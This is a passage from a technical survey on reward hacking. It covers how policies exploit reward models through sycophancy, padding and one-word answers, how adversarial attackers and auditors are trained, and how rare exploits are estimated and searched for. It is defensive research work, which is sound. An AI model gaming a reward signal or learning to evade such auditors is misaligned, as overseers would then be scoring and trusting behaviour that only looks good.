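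An equilibrium also doesn't guarantee an accurate scorer. Leaving aside the small penalty and bonus, suppose the scorer rejects every step. The generator's best response is to write only wrong steps, which earn 0 instead of −1. The scorer is then always right and neither player can improve, even though the scorer can't recognize a correct step. Juneja and colleagues avoided this outcome in practice by taking half of the scorer's training data from reference solutions. The other half came from current and past versions of the generator.

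Kim and Lee (2026) proved a stronger guarantee in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. In a prover-verifier game, one prover writes convincing honest solutions, a "sneaky" prover writes convincing wrong ones, and a verifier tries to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. At any equilibrium of Kim and Lee's version, the verifier accepts the honest prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution. In the proof, the verifier chooses its strategy first. The proof also assumes that a perfect verifier is among the options, which is false for a scorer with limited capacity. Finally, it assumes that the sneaky prover will find any wrong solution that gets through, which is false for an attacker that stops exploring.

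### How well adversarially trained scorers work

Juneja and colleagues used Llama models with 8 billion parameters for both players. They tested the scorer by having it guide four larger models through five mathematics benchmarks, with up to five attempts at each step. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model, but the individual results in its table average only 2.3. Accuracy didn't improve on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data. The largest gain, 5.2 points, was on OlympiadBench.

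The scorer also worked as a training signal, helping raise a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on MATH500 from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% for the earlier process reward model. The reward in these runs also depended on whether the final answer was correct, so a policy that exploited only the scorer would have missed part of the reward.

The generator's errors became subtler as training went on. In a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd numbers and later averaged two probabilities that needed different weights. But the finished scorer still accepted solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator struggled to write such errors, which would have given the scorer little chance to learn to catch them.

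Training in the game can also make a policy worse at its main task. In Kim and Lee's experiments, a prover trained in the ordinary game solved 22.3% of school mathematics problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 57.0%. They avoided this drop by keeping the second model fixed and training a separate model to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check. This approach solved 56.9% of the problems.

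### Which data and which policy to keep

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested repeated retraining with ordinary policy training as the attack. In each of four rounds, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses from the latest policy to 1,000 instructions. The main reward models had 70 million parameters and the policy 410 million. The study compared three design choices:

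| Choice | Options | Most robust |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | Newest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds |
| Reward | Newest reward model, several combined, or one with averaged weights | Little difference |
| Starting policy | Original, last round's, or a blend | Original |

Over-optimization became milder with each round. In round 1, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By round 4, if each policy started from the original one, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained under every design.

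Keeping the comparisons from all rounds also gave the reward model up to four times as much data. When the researchers held the amount of data fixed, mixing in older rounds was only slightly better than using the newest round alone. The advantage of keeping everything therefore came mostly from having more data here, whereas in the two-trick case it came from preventing the reward model from forgetting old exploits.

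Repairing the reward model didn't necessarily fix a policy that had already exploited it. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimized again in round 2, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. Blending the policy with its earlier weights helped on average, but not in the worst runs.

Another approach is to repair the reward system during the training run. *EvoRS* (2026) diagnoses failures in the policy's current outputs and revises the reward system to address them. On writing tasks, exploits became more common under the baseline methods, but stayed rarer with EvoRS and declined further after a revision.

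### Training a detector against the attacker

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model frozen and train a separate detector, called the Auditor. The attacker, called the Hacker, is a language model that tries to score highly without being detected. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates A, the probability that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

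R + 0.5 · log A

minus a KL penalty, where R is the reward model's score. A response that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses 0.05 points, and one it considers 1% likely loses 2.3.

The software picks out exploits for training the Auditor by calculating two numbers for each of the Hacker's responses. G measures how far the response outscores the preferred answer in the original data, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures how closely, inside the reward model, the change from the rejected answer to the Hacker's response matches the change from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The software then selects responses with a high value of (1 − C) · G. With G = 1.5, this value is 1.2 if C is 0.2 and 0.15 if C is 0.9.

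A replay buffer stores up to 1,000 past exploits that the Auditor failed to detect. When the buffer is full, the software discards the exploits that the Auditor now detects easily. If the Auditor later stops detecting one of these, the buffer no longer has it. A smaller buffer worked less well, but increasing the size to 2,000 exploits brought almost no benefit.

Once this game ends, the Auditor is frozen and a new policy trains on a "gated" reward, R · A^γ, with γ set to 2 for most tasks. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.71 if A is 0.89, the Auditor's average estimate for genuine responses, and 0.04 if A is 0.21, its average for exploits. The formula needs positive scores. If R were −4, a low A would raise the reward toward zero and favor the suspected exploit, so a developer would have to rescale negative scores first.

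The main test measured sycophancy, here the rate at which a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 |
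| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| Reward gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

Retraining on the Hacker's outputs removed 24.5 of the 33.5 points that plain training had added, and gating removed another 6.7 while preserving nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix, while the Auditor keeps checking responses throughout training. But the Auditor doesn't change during training either, so the policy might learn to evade it in a longer run. The experiment included only one round of retraining, so it doesn't show how gating compares with several.

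### Whether one defense protects against other attacks

Exploits and defenses both carried over between tasks in these experiments. A Hacker trained only to cheat on code tests became more sycophantic, and its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. These figures appear to be for Llama-2-7B, whose starting rates they match. An Auditor trained on sycophancy recognized needlessly long answers fairly well, and one trained on long answers recognized sycophancy fairly well, but neither was much better than chance at detecting cheating on code.

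Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this more systematically. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models against different attacks, then edited rejected responses for up to 512 steps until they outscored the preferred ones. In a further test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and counted any rise in its score as a success. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

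| Trained against | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Small changes to embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
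| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Each defense helped most against the attack it was trained on and somewhat less against others. No model was trained on plausible word swaps, in which a language model suggests the replacements, and those swaps still succeeded almost every time. The combined defense raised the average number of steps they needed from 49 to 83. For models that rank search results, training against inserted sentences made attacks that used typos and word edits slightly more successful.

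The combined defense also helped in policy training. A judge preferred policies trained with the more robust 8-billion-parameter reward model in about 46% of comparisons and policies trained with the ordinary one in 40% to 43%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

The same limit applies even when few attacks still succeed after retraining. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, searched for harmful requests that fooled a policy, its reward model or both. A language model built each request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and wrote one harmful and one safe response. The team repaired the reward model first, because a policy trained on the old one would have kept learning from that model's mistakes. The share of attacks that exposed a failure then fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The paper describes no new attack method for the second round, so the fall mainly shows resistance to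 requests built this way. Liang and colleagues note that ARES isn't designed to stop attacks such as GCG's token suffixes.

### When to stop

It is a poor reason to stop that the attacker inside the loop succeeds less often. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) warns that a verifier can do well during training by recognizing a "tell", a superficial habit of the prover it plays against. The remedy is to freeze the verifier and give the prover far more resources. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tested with separately trained sneaky provers over five rounds and measured how many training steps they needed to find an exploit. The step count is more informative than a pass or fail because it can show progress even when every attack succeeds.

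A developer can reasonably stop when all of these conditions hold:

1. A new attacker, with a different seed and a larger budget than any in the loop, finds no confirmed exploit that the planned training run is likely to reach.
2. At least one attack method that the loop never used gives the same result.
3. The latest scorer still rejects the finds from every earlier round.
4. Another round no longer improves the trained policy, on an independent measure of quality, by more than the usual difference between random seeds.

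If the third condition fails, the loop is repeating earlier work, and the developer should put the outputs found in earlier rounds back into the training data before attacking again. The fourth condition may be met while exploits remain, as in the four-round experiment, where the gains leveled off before over-optimization had disappeared. More rounds of the same kind would then bring little improvement for the effort, and a different attack or a larger reward model may help more.

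### Signs of over-correction

The developer should stop earlier and return to the previous version if retraining has made the scorer reject good answers. Liang and colleagues measured this by how often the policy refused harmless requests. When they left out the training data meant to prevent such refusals, the safety score on one benchmark rose from 0.97 to 0.99, but wrongful refusals rose from 10% to 19%. They argue that removing the last 4.3% of failures would similarly increase wrongful refusals, though they didn't test a further repair.

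In Adversarial Reward Auditing, doubling the Hacker's incentive to avoid detection lowered sycophancy slightly, from 36.4% to 34.9%, while helpfulness fell from 78.6 to 73.9. Setting γ too high also began to suppress good responses. If a correction reduces the exploit only slightly and causes a larger loss elsewhere, it has probably gone too far.

Lower accuracy on ordinary comparisons is a less reliable sign. Tamber and colleagues found that their most strongly trained reward model had a higher loss on ordinary data than the original but produced better policies.

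A more direct test uses good answers that superficially resemble the exploits. These could include correct answers full of unusual symbols, such as program code, if the scorer was retrained on gibberish, or long answers that need their length if it was retrained on padded answers. The scorer should still rank them above plainly written wrong ones. This test would detect the bias against padding that Fein and colleagues found in several newer reward models.

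## What a search that finds nothing shows

A failed search can support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that this particular attacker failed, which is all that directly follows when, for example, Bukharin and colleagues report that their attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining. Stronger claims need other evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What may still be true |
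|---|---|---|
| This attacker found nothing | A search that works, with its budget and limits | Another attacker would succeed |
| Exploits are rare in a given set of outputs | Many random samples from that set, or a search that corrects for where it looked | Rare exploits exist and could become common |
| No exploit exists | A check of every possible output, or a proof | Exploits exist outside the outputs covered |

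A failed search is stronger evidence that a reward model lacks a weakness if the attacker was likely to find that weakness. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a reward model has a certain kind of weakness. If the attacker finds such weaknesses 80% of the time when they exist, a failed search lowers that probability to 17%. If the attacker finds them 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%.

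A large number of attempts doesn't make up for a weak method. In the controlled experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, style rewriting never succeeded in 50 attempts per prompt, while Adv-RM succeeded against the same target reward model on every test prompt.

### How rare exploits must be

Random sampling supports a claim about rarity. If a policy produces an exploit with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

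p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 clean samples, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. A training run of 300 steps with 256 samples per step draws 76,800 samples, so at that rate it would contain about 23 exploits. The developer would need about 230,000 clean samples to bring the expected number below one, and about 4.5 million to bring the chance of any exploit below 5%.

The calculation assumes that the quality check catches every exploit. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. Repeated samples from the same prompts are also less informative than samples from different prompts. If the 10,000 samples came from 100 prompts and a flaw appears on only 1% of prompts, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 would reveal it.

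The limit also applies only to the policy that produced the samples, and training changes that policy. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is well within the limit, but training can make it common if the reward model scores it highly enough. The developer therefore has to sample again as training proceeds. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about deployment, where a change in the inputs can make a rare failure much more common.

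### Failures that random testing misses

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how many tests it took to find failures in simulated agents. In a task that required keeping a humanoid body standing, the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of 10,000 episodes would have had a 91% chance of recording no falls. Even 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's training had used, would have recorded none about 7% of the time.

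The team then trained a network to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall. They needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall when they used this network to choose positions. On a driving task, the median dropped from 1,000 episodes to 5.

Such a predictor is hard to train because it needs examples of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ ordinary samples. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. This works only if the final agent fails in similar ways, which may not hold for reward models because retraining can change which exploits a policy can find.

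A simpler search restarted the agent from every position that had led to a fall during training. This usually worked better than random testing, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all those positions and still fell from others. Similarly, a reward model that rejects every exploit found in earlier rounds could still have others.

A guided search can also estimate how often failures occur if it corrects for where it looked. If the search uses a starting position 100 times as often as it normally occurs, each failure from that position counts as one hundredth of a failure. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing. When they compared 50 versions of the agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version they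 picked using the guided estimate was more than three times as reliable as the one they picked using random testing.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to text. Its software pauses a language model partway through writing many responses, groups the unfinished responses, copies those in rare groups, and drops some from common ones. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the final estimate is correct on average. In one test, a small model wrote a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. With a budget of 14,336 samples, ordinary sampling would find no toxic story 84% of the time. The best version of the new method found none in 2.9% of runs.

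When the software grouped the responses at random, however, its estimate was zero in 91% of runs. Estimates can be correct on average even when most of them are zero, because a few large ones balance the zeros. Even the best version's estimates varied by more than the probability being estimated, so a single run could be far off.

### Extrapolating to more samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from a clean test by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's output shows a certain behavior, even if no sampled output does. They convert each probability to a score

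ψ = −log(−log p)

and take the ten highest scores. To these they fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3, and on a straight line it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.69, or 2%, for 100,000.

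The main experiments used requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on data from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low. This margin is wide, since the true value for a forecast of 2% could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%.

A developer could use the method to estimate how likely a policy is to write a known exploit, such as the single word "Solution", on the riskiest of a million prompts. But someone has to specify the exploit first, so the method can't reveal an unknown one. Jones and colleagues also assume later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they studied fixed models. For a policy in training, the forecast applies only to the version the developer measured.

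### Searching for many kinds of attack

A search for the highest score tends to return variants of one trick. Shihab and Afrin instead used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best attack of each kind. They edited correct mathematical solutions and sorted the edits into 25 cells, one for each combination of five types and five sizes. The five types were adding an unjustified conclusion, padding the solution with needless checks, stating a wrong answer in formal language, replacing the final number with a nearby one, and repeating a wrong answer.

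At each step, the software picks a stored attack and changes its type or moves its size up or down one level. It then applies the new edit to the same solution, confirms that the answer is wrong and gets the reward model's score. If the new attack raises the score more than the one already stored in that cell, it replaces it. The resulting archive shows which kinds of edit raise the score and by how much.

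"Coverage" of the archive can mean three things:

- *Visited cells* are those in which the software scored at least one valid edit.
- *Exploited cells* are those in which it found a wrong solution that scored higher than the correct original.
- *Repaired cells* are those for which someone has established an upper limit on the rise in score that remains after retraining.

A cell may still contain an exploit even if the search visited it and found none, because each cell covers a huge number of possible texts. Training the reward model on one example from a cell also isn't enough to show that the cell has been repaired.

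It is tempting to assume that repairing 96% of the cells leaves only 4% of the original danger. Shihab and Afrin tested this with a simulated grid of 576 cells whose severity they knew, where severity is the largest possible rise in score in a cell. Severity started at up to 1, and the simulation reduced it to 0.017 in every cell the search had found:

| Cells repaired | Worst remaining severity |
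|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

With 99.8% of cells repaired, the one remaining cell was still nine times as severe as a repaired one. The worst cell may always be among those the search missed, so repairing any fraction below 100% doesn't limit the worst case. It does limit the average. If 96% of cells have a severity of 0.017 and the rest have at most 1, average severity is at most 0.056. That limit is of little use in training, because an optimizer favors the outputs with the highest scores instead of choosing among cells at random.

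### A limit based on distance

To limit the worst case, a developer needs to know how far any possible attack could be from one already tested. Shihab and Afrin prove that

worst severity ≤ ε + L · r

where ε is the highest severity among the tested attacks after repair, L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance, and r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one.

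When applied to the archive for a Qwen process reward model, with ε = 0.02 and L = 0.46, the formula gave r = 1 and a limit of 0.48 after tests of the five most severe cells. Testing 20 of the 25 cells gave the same limit, because at least one type of edit was still missing. r fell to 0 and the limit to 0.02 only when the tests included all 25 cells.

Shihab and Afrin warn that none of these figures is a guarantee, for five reasons:

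1. They set severity to zero in cells where the search found no exploit, but a better search might find one.
2. Their L is the largest rate of change they observed, and the true maximum could be higher.
3. They measured distance between cells, so r = 0 doesn't mean they had tested every text within a cell.
4. They used the share of exploited cells in place of the share of repaired ones.
5. They had no limit on how much retraining might worsen the cells it didn't target.

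The third problem is probably the hardest to solve. A useful distance measure would have to put two texts close together only when the reward model's errors on them are similar, but changing one word can change a score greatly.

### Padding, transfer and repair

On the real reward model, the search exploited 10 of the 25 cells when the score for a solution was the mean of its step scores. Nearly all the successful attacks padded a wrong solution with needless checks. If a solution has k steps with a mean score of r̄, adding m steps with a mean score of ū changes the overall mean by

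(m / (k + m)) · (ū − r̄)

If a solution's score is the mean of its step scores, adding four steps that score 0.95 to four that average 0.70 raises it by 0.125. If the score is the lowest step score, adding steps can't raise it. With the lowest-step rule, the same search found one exploit, compared with 44 for the mean. On harder problems from MATH-500, the lowest-step rule still allowed 19 exploits, compared with 41 for the mean, but the largest rise in score was 0.02, compared with 0.23.

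In a control experiment, empty filler and restatements of the goal produced 47 exploits, which showed that the padding didn't need to look like checking. Changing numbers, dropping steps and swapping arithmetic operands produced none.

If any rise in score counts, nearly all exploits transferred between Qwen and a second process reward model. The second model had exploits in all 25 cells, compared with 10 for Qwen. But its score never rose by more than 0.005, while Qwen's rose by as much as 0.294, so the model with exploits in more cells was less vulnerable.

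To test a repair, Shihab and Afrin collected exploits on 53 problems, fine-tuned the Qwen model on them and ran a new search on 54 other problems. The number of problems with an exploit fell from 8 to between 2 and 4, depending on the training seed, and the largest rise fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. The repaired model was better at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones, but its scores were less accurate as probabilities that a solution was correct.

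In another experiment, on MATH-500, the search found no exploits after repair. That search used the same 25 cells, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of attack. Shihab and Afrin also tried to test whether repair protects against a type of edit left out of the retraining, but they couldn't because every exploit available for retraining belonged to that type.

Random edits and trying every cell did as well as MAP-Elites. With 45 attempts per problem, the largest rise in score averaged 0.021 for MAP-Elites, 0.022 for random edits and 0.024 for trying every cell. It averaged 0.009 for a search that kept only its single strongest attack. After fine-tuning on exploits from any of these three simpler searches, exploits remained on 2 of the 54 problems, no more than with MAP-Elites. With only 25 cells, a developer can try them all. The advantage of the MAP-Elites archive is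 that it records what the search covered.

### When the search itself is broken

A software fault can produce the same result as a robust reward model. Because of such a fault, Shihab and Afrin's code recorded only zeros for a Skywork process reward model, so their run showed no exploits, no exploited cells and no transfer from other models. Tiwari and colleagues, however, easily fooled a small model from the same series.

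Gradient masking is harder to notice. A model has masked gradients when inputs that fool it exist but its gradients don't lead an attacker toward them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses for image classifiers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to them broke six completely and one partly.

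One defense for image classifiers encoded the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. Small changes in brightness usually left the row unchanged, so the gradient was useless for finding an attack. An attack designed for this defense left the classifier 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to zero by using the real encoding to compute the output but replacing it with a smooth function to compute gradients. Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Averaging the gradient over many random versions cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

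Gradient masking can also affect models that score text. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict has no simple gradient, and a score based on the lowest-scoring step has a gradient only for that step. Masking may explain why a token search failed on a Qwen process reward model that training later exploited.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, which also apply to attacks on reward models:

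- An attack that takes one gradient step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack that sees only scores does better than one that also uses gradients.
- Random sampling finds exploits that a gradient attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.

The absence of these signs does not prove that the gradients are useful. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticize researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test, since some masked gradients produce none of the five signs.

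### What a proof can cover

A developer can check every output if the set is small enough. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, scoring every one-token response to a prompt is easy. But there are about 16 billion two-token responses and 10⁵¹ ten-token ones, so checking them all soon becomes impossible.

A proof can cover infinitely many outputs if it concerns a narrow type of attack. For example, under the lowest-step rule, an attacker can't raise a solution's lowest score by adding steps to the end, no matter how many. But the proof doesn't cover replacing the whole solution with one harmless sentence, which is how the policy trained by Tiwari and colleagues exploited this rule.

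Certificates can also cover changes to the reward model's parameters instead of the text. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the smallest parameter change that would turn a response from above average to below average, or the reverse. Training then gives less weight to responses for which a small change is enough. This reduced reward hacking in their experiments. However, if the reward model overrates a response by a wide margin, only a large change would reverse its rating, so the method would treat the response as reliable.

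Certificates for image classifiers typically guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the label. A similar guarantee for text could cover small edits to a particular answer, but a policy in training can write something entirely different. A proof that no exploit exists also needs an exact definition of a bad output. Such definitions sometimes exist in mathematics and programming, but nobody has one for essays. Developers of a general-purpose reward model can therefore realistically prove only narrow claims, and have to rely on searches and sampling for the rest.

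### A protocol for reporting a null result

A developer can make a failed search more informative as follows:

1. Check that the software reads scores correctly, using outputs of known quality.
2. Plant weaknesses as a positive control. One way is to add a bonus to the score whenever a response contains a certain feature, without telling the people who run the search. Some of the features should be as rare as the exploits the search is meant to find. If the search misses them, its failure on the real reward model means little. Even finding 20 out of 20 leaves a plausible miss rate of up to 14%, and real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.
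3. Use several kinds of attacker, including at least one that needs no gradients. Count a prompt as exploited if any of them succeeds. Two attackers that each succeed on 30% of prompts may together succeed on anything from 30% to 60%.
4. Loosen the limits on length, fluency and distance from the original policy. The highest score found should rise or stay the same. If it falls, the optimizer is at fault.
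5. Have someone who knows how the reward model was repaired design a new attack on it. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to a test set, so any later change to the reward model calls for another one.
6. Sample the policy that will enter training, calculate the 3/n limit, and repeat this at intervals during the run.
7. Report the budget, including the number of scores computed, training steps, random seeds, prompts and attempts per prompt, along with the limits on the outputs. Compare it with the planned training run. If that run will score more outputs than the search did, training could find what the search missed.

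The conclusion should cover only what the search tested. For example, a developer might report that four attackers scored two million English answers of up to 1,000 tokens and produced no confirmed exploit, and that the same attackers together found 19 of 20 planted weaknesses.
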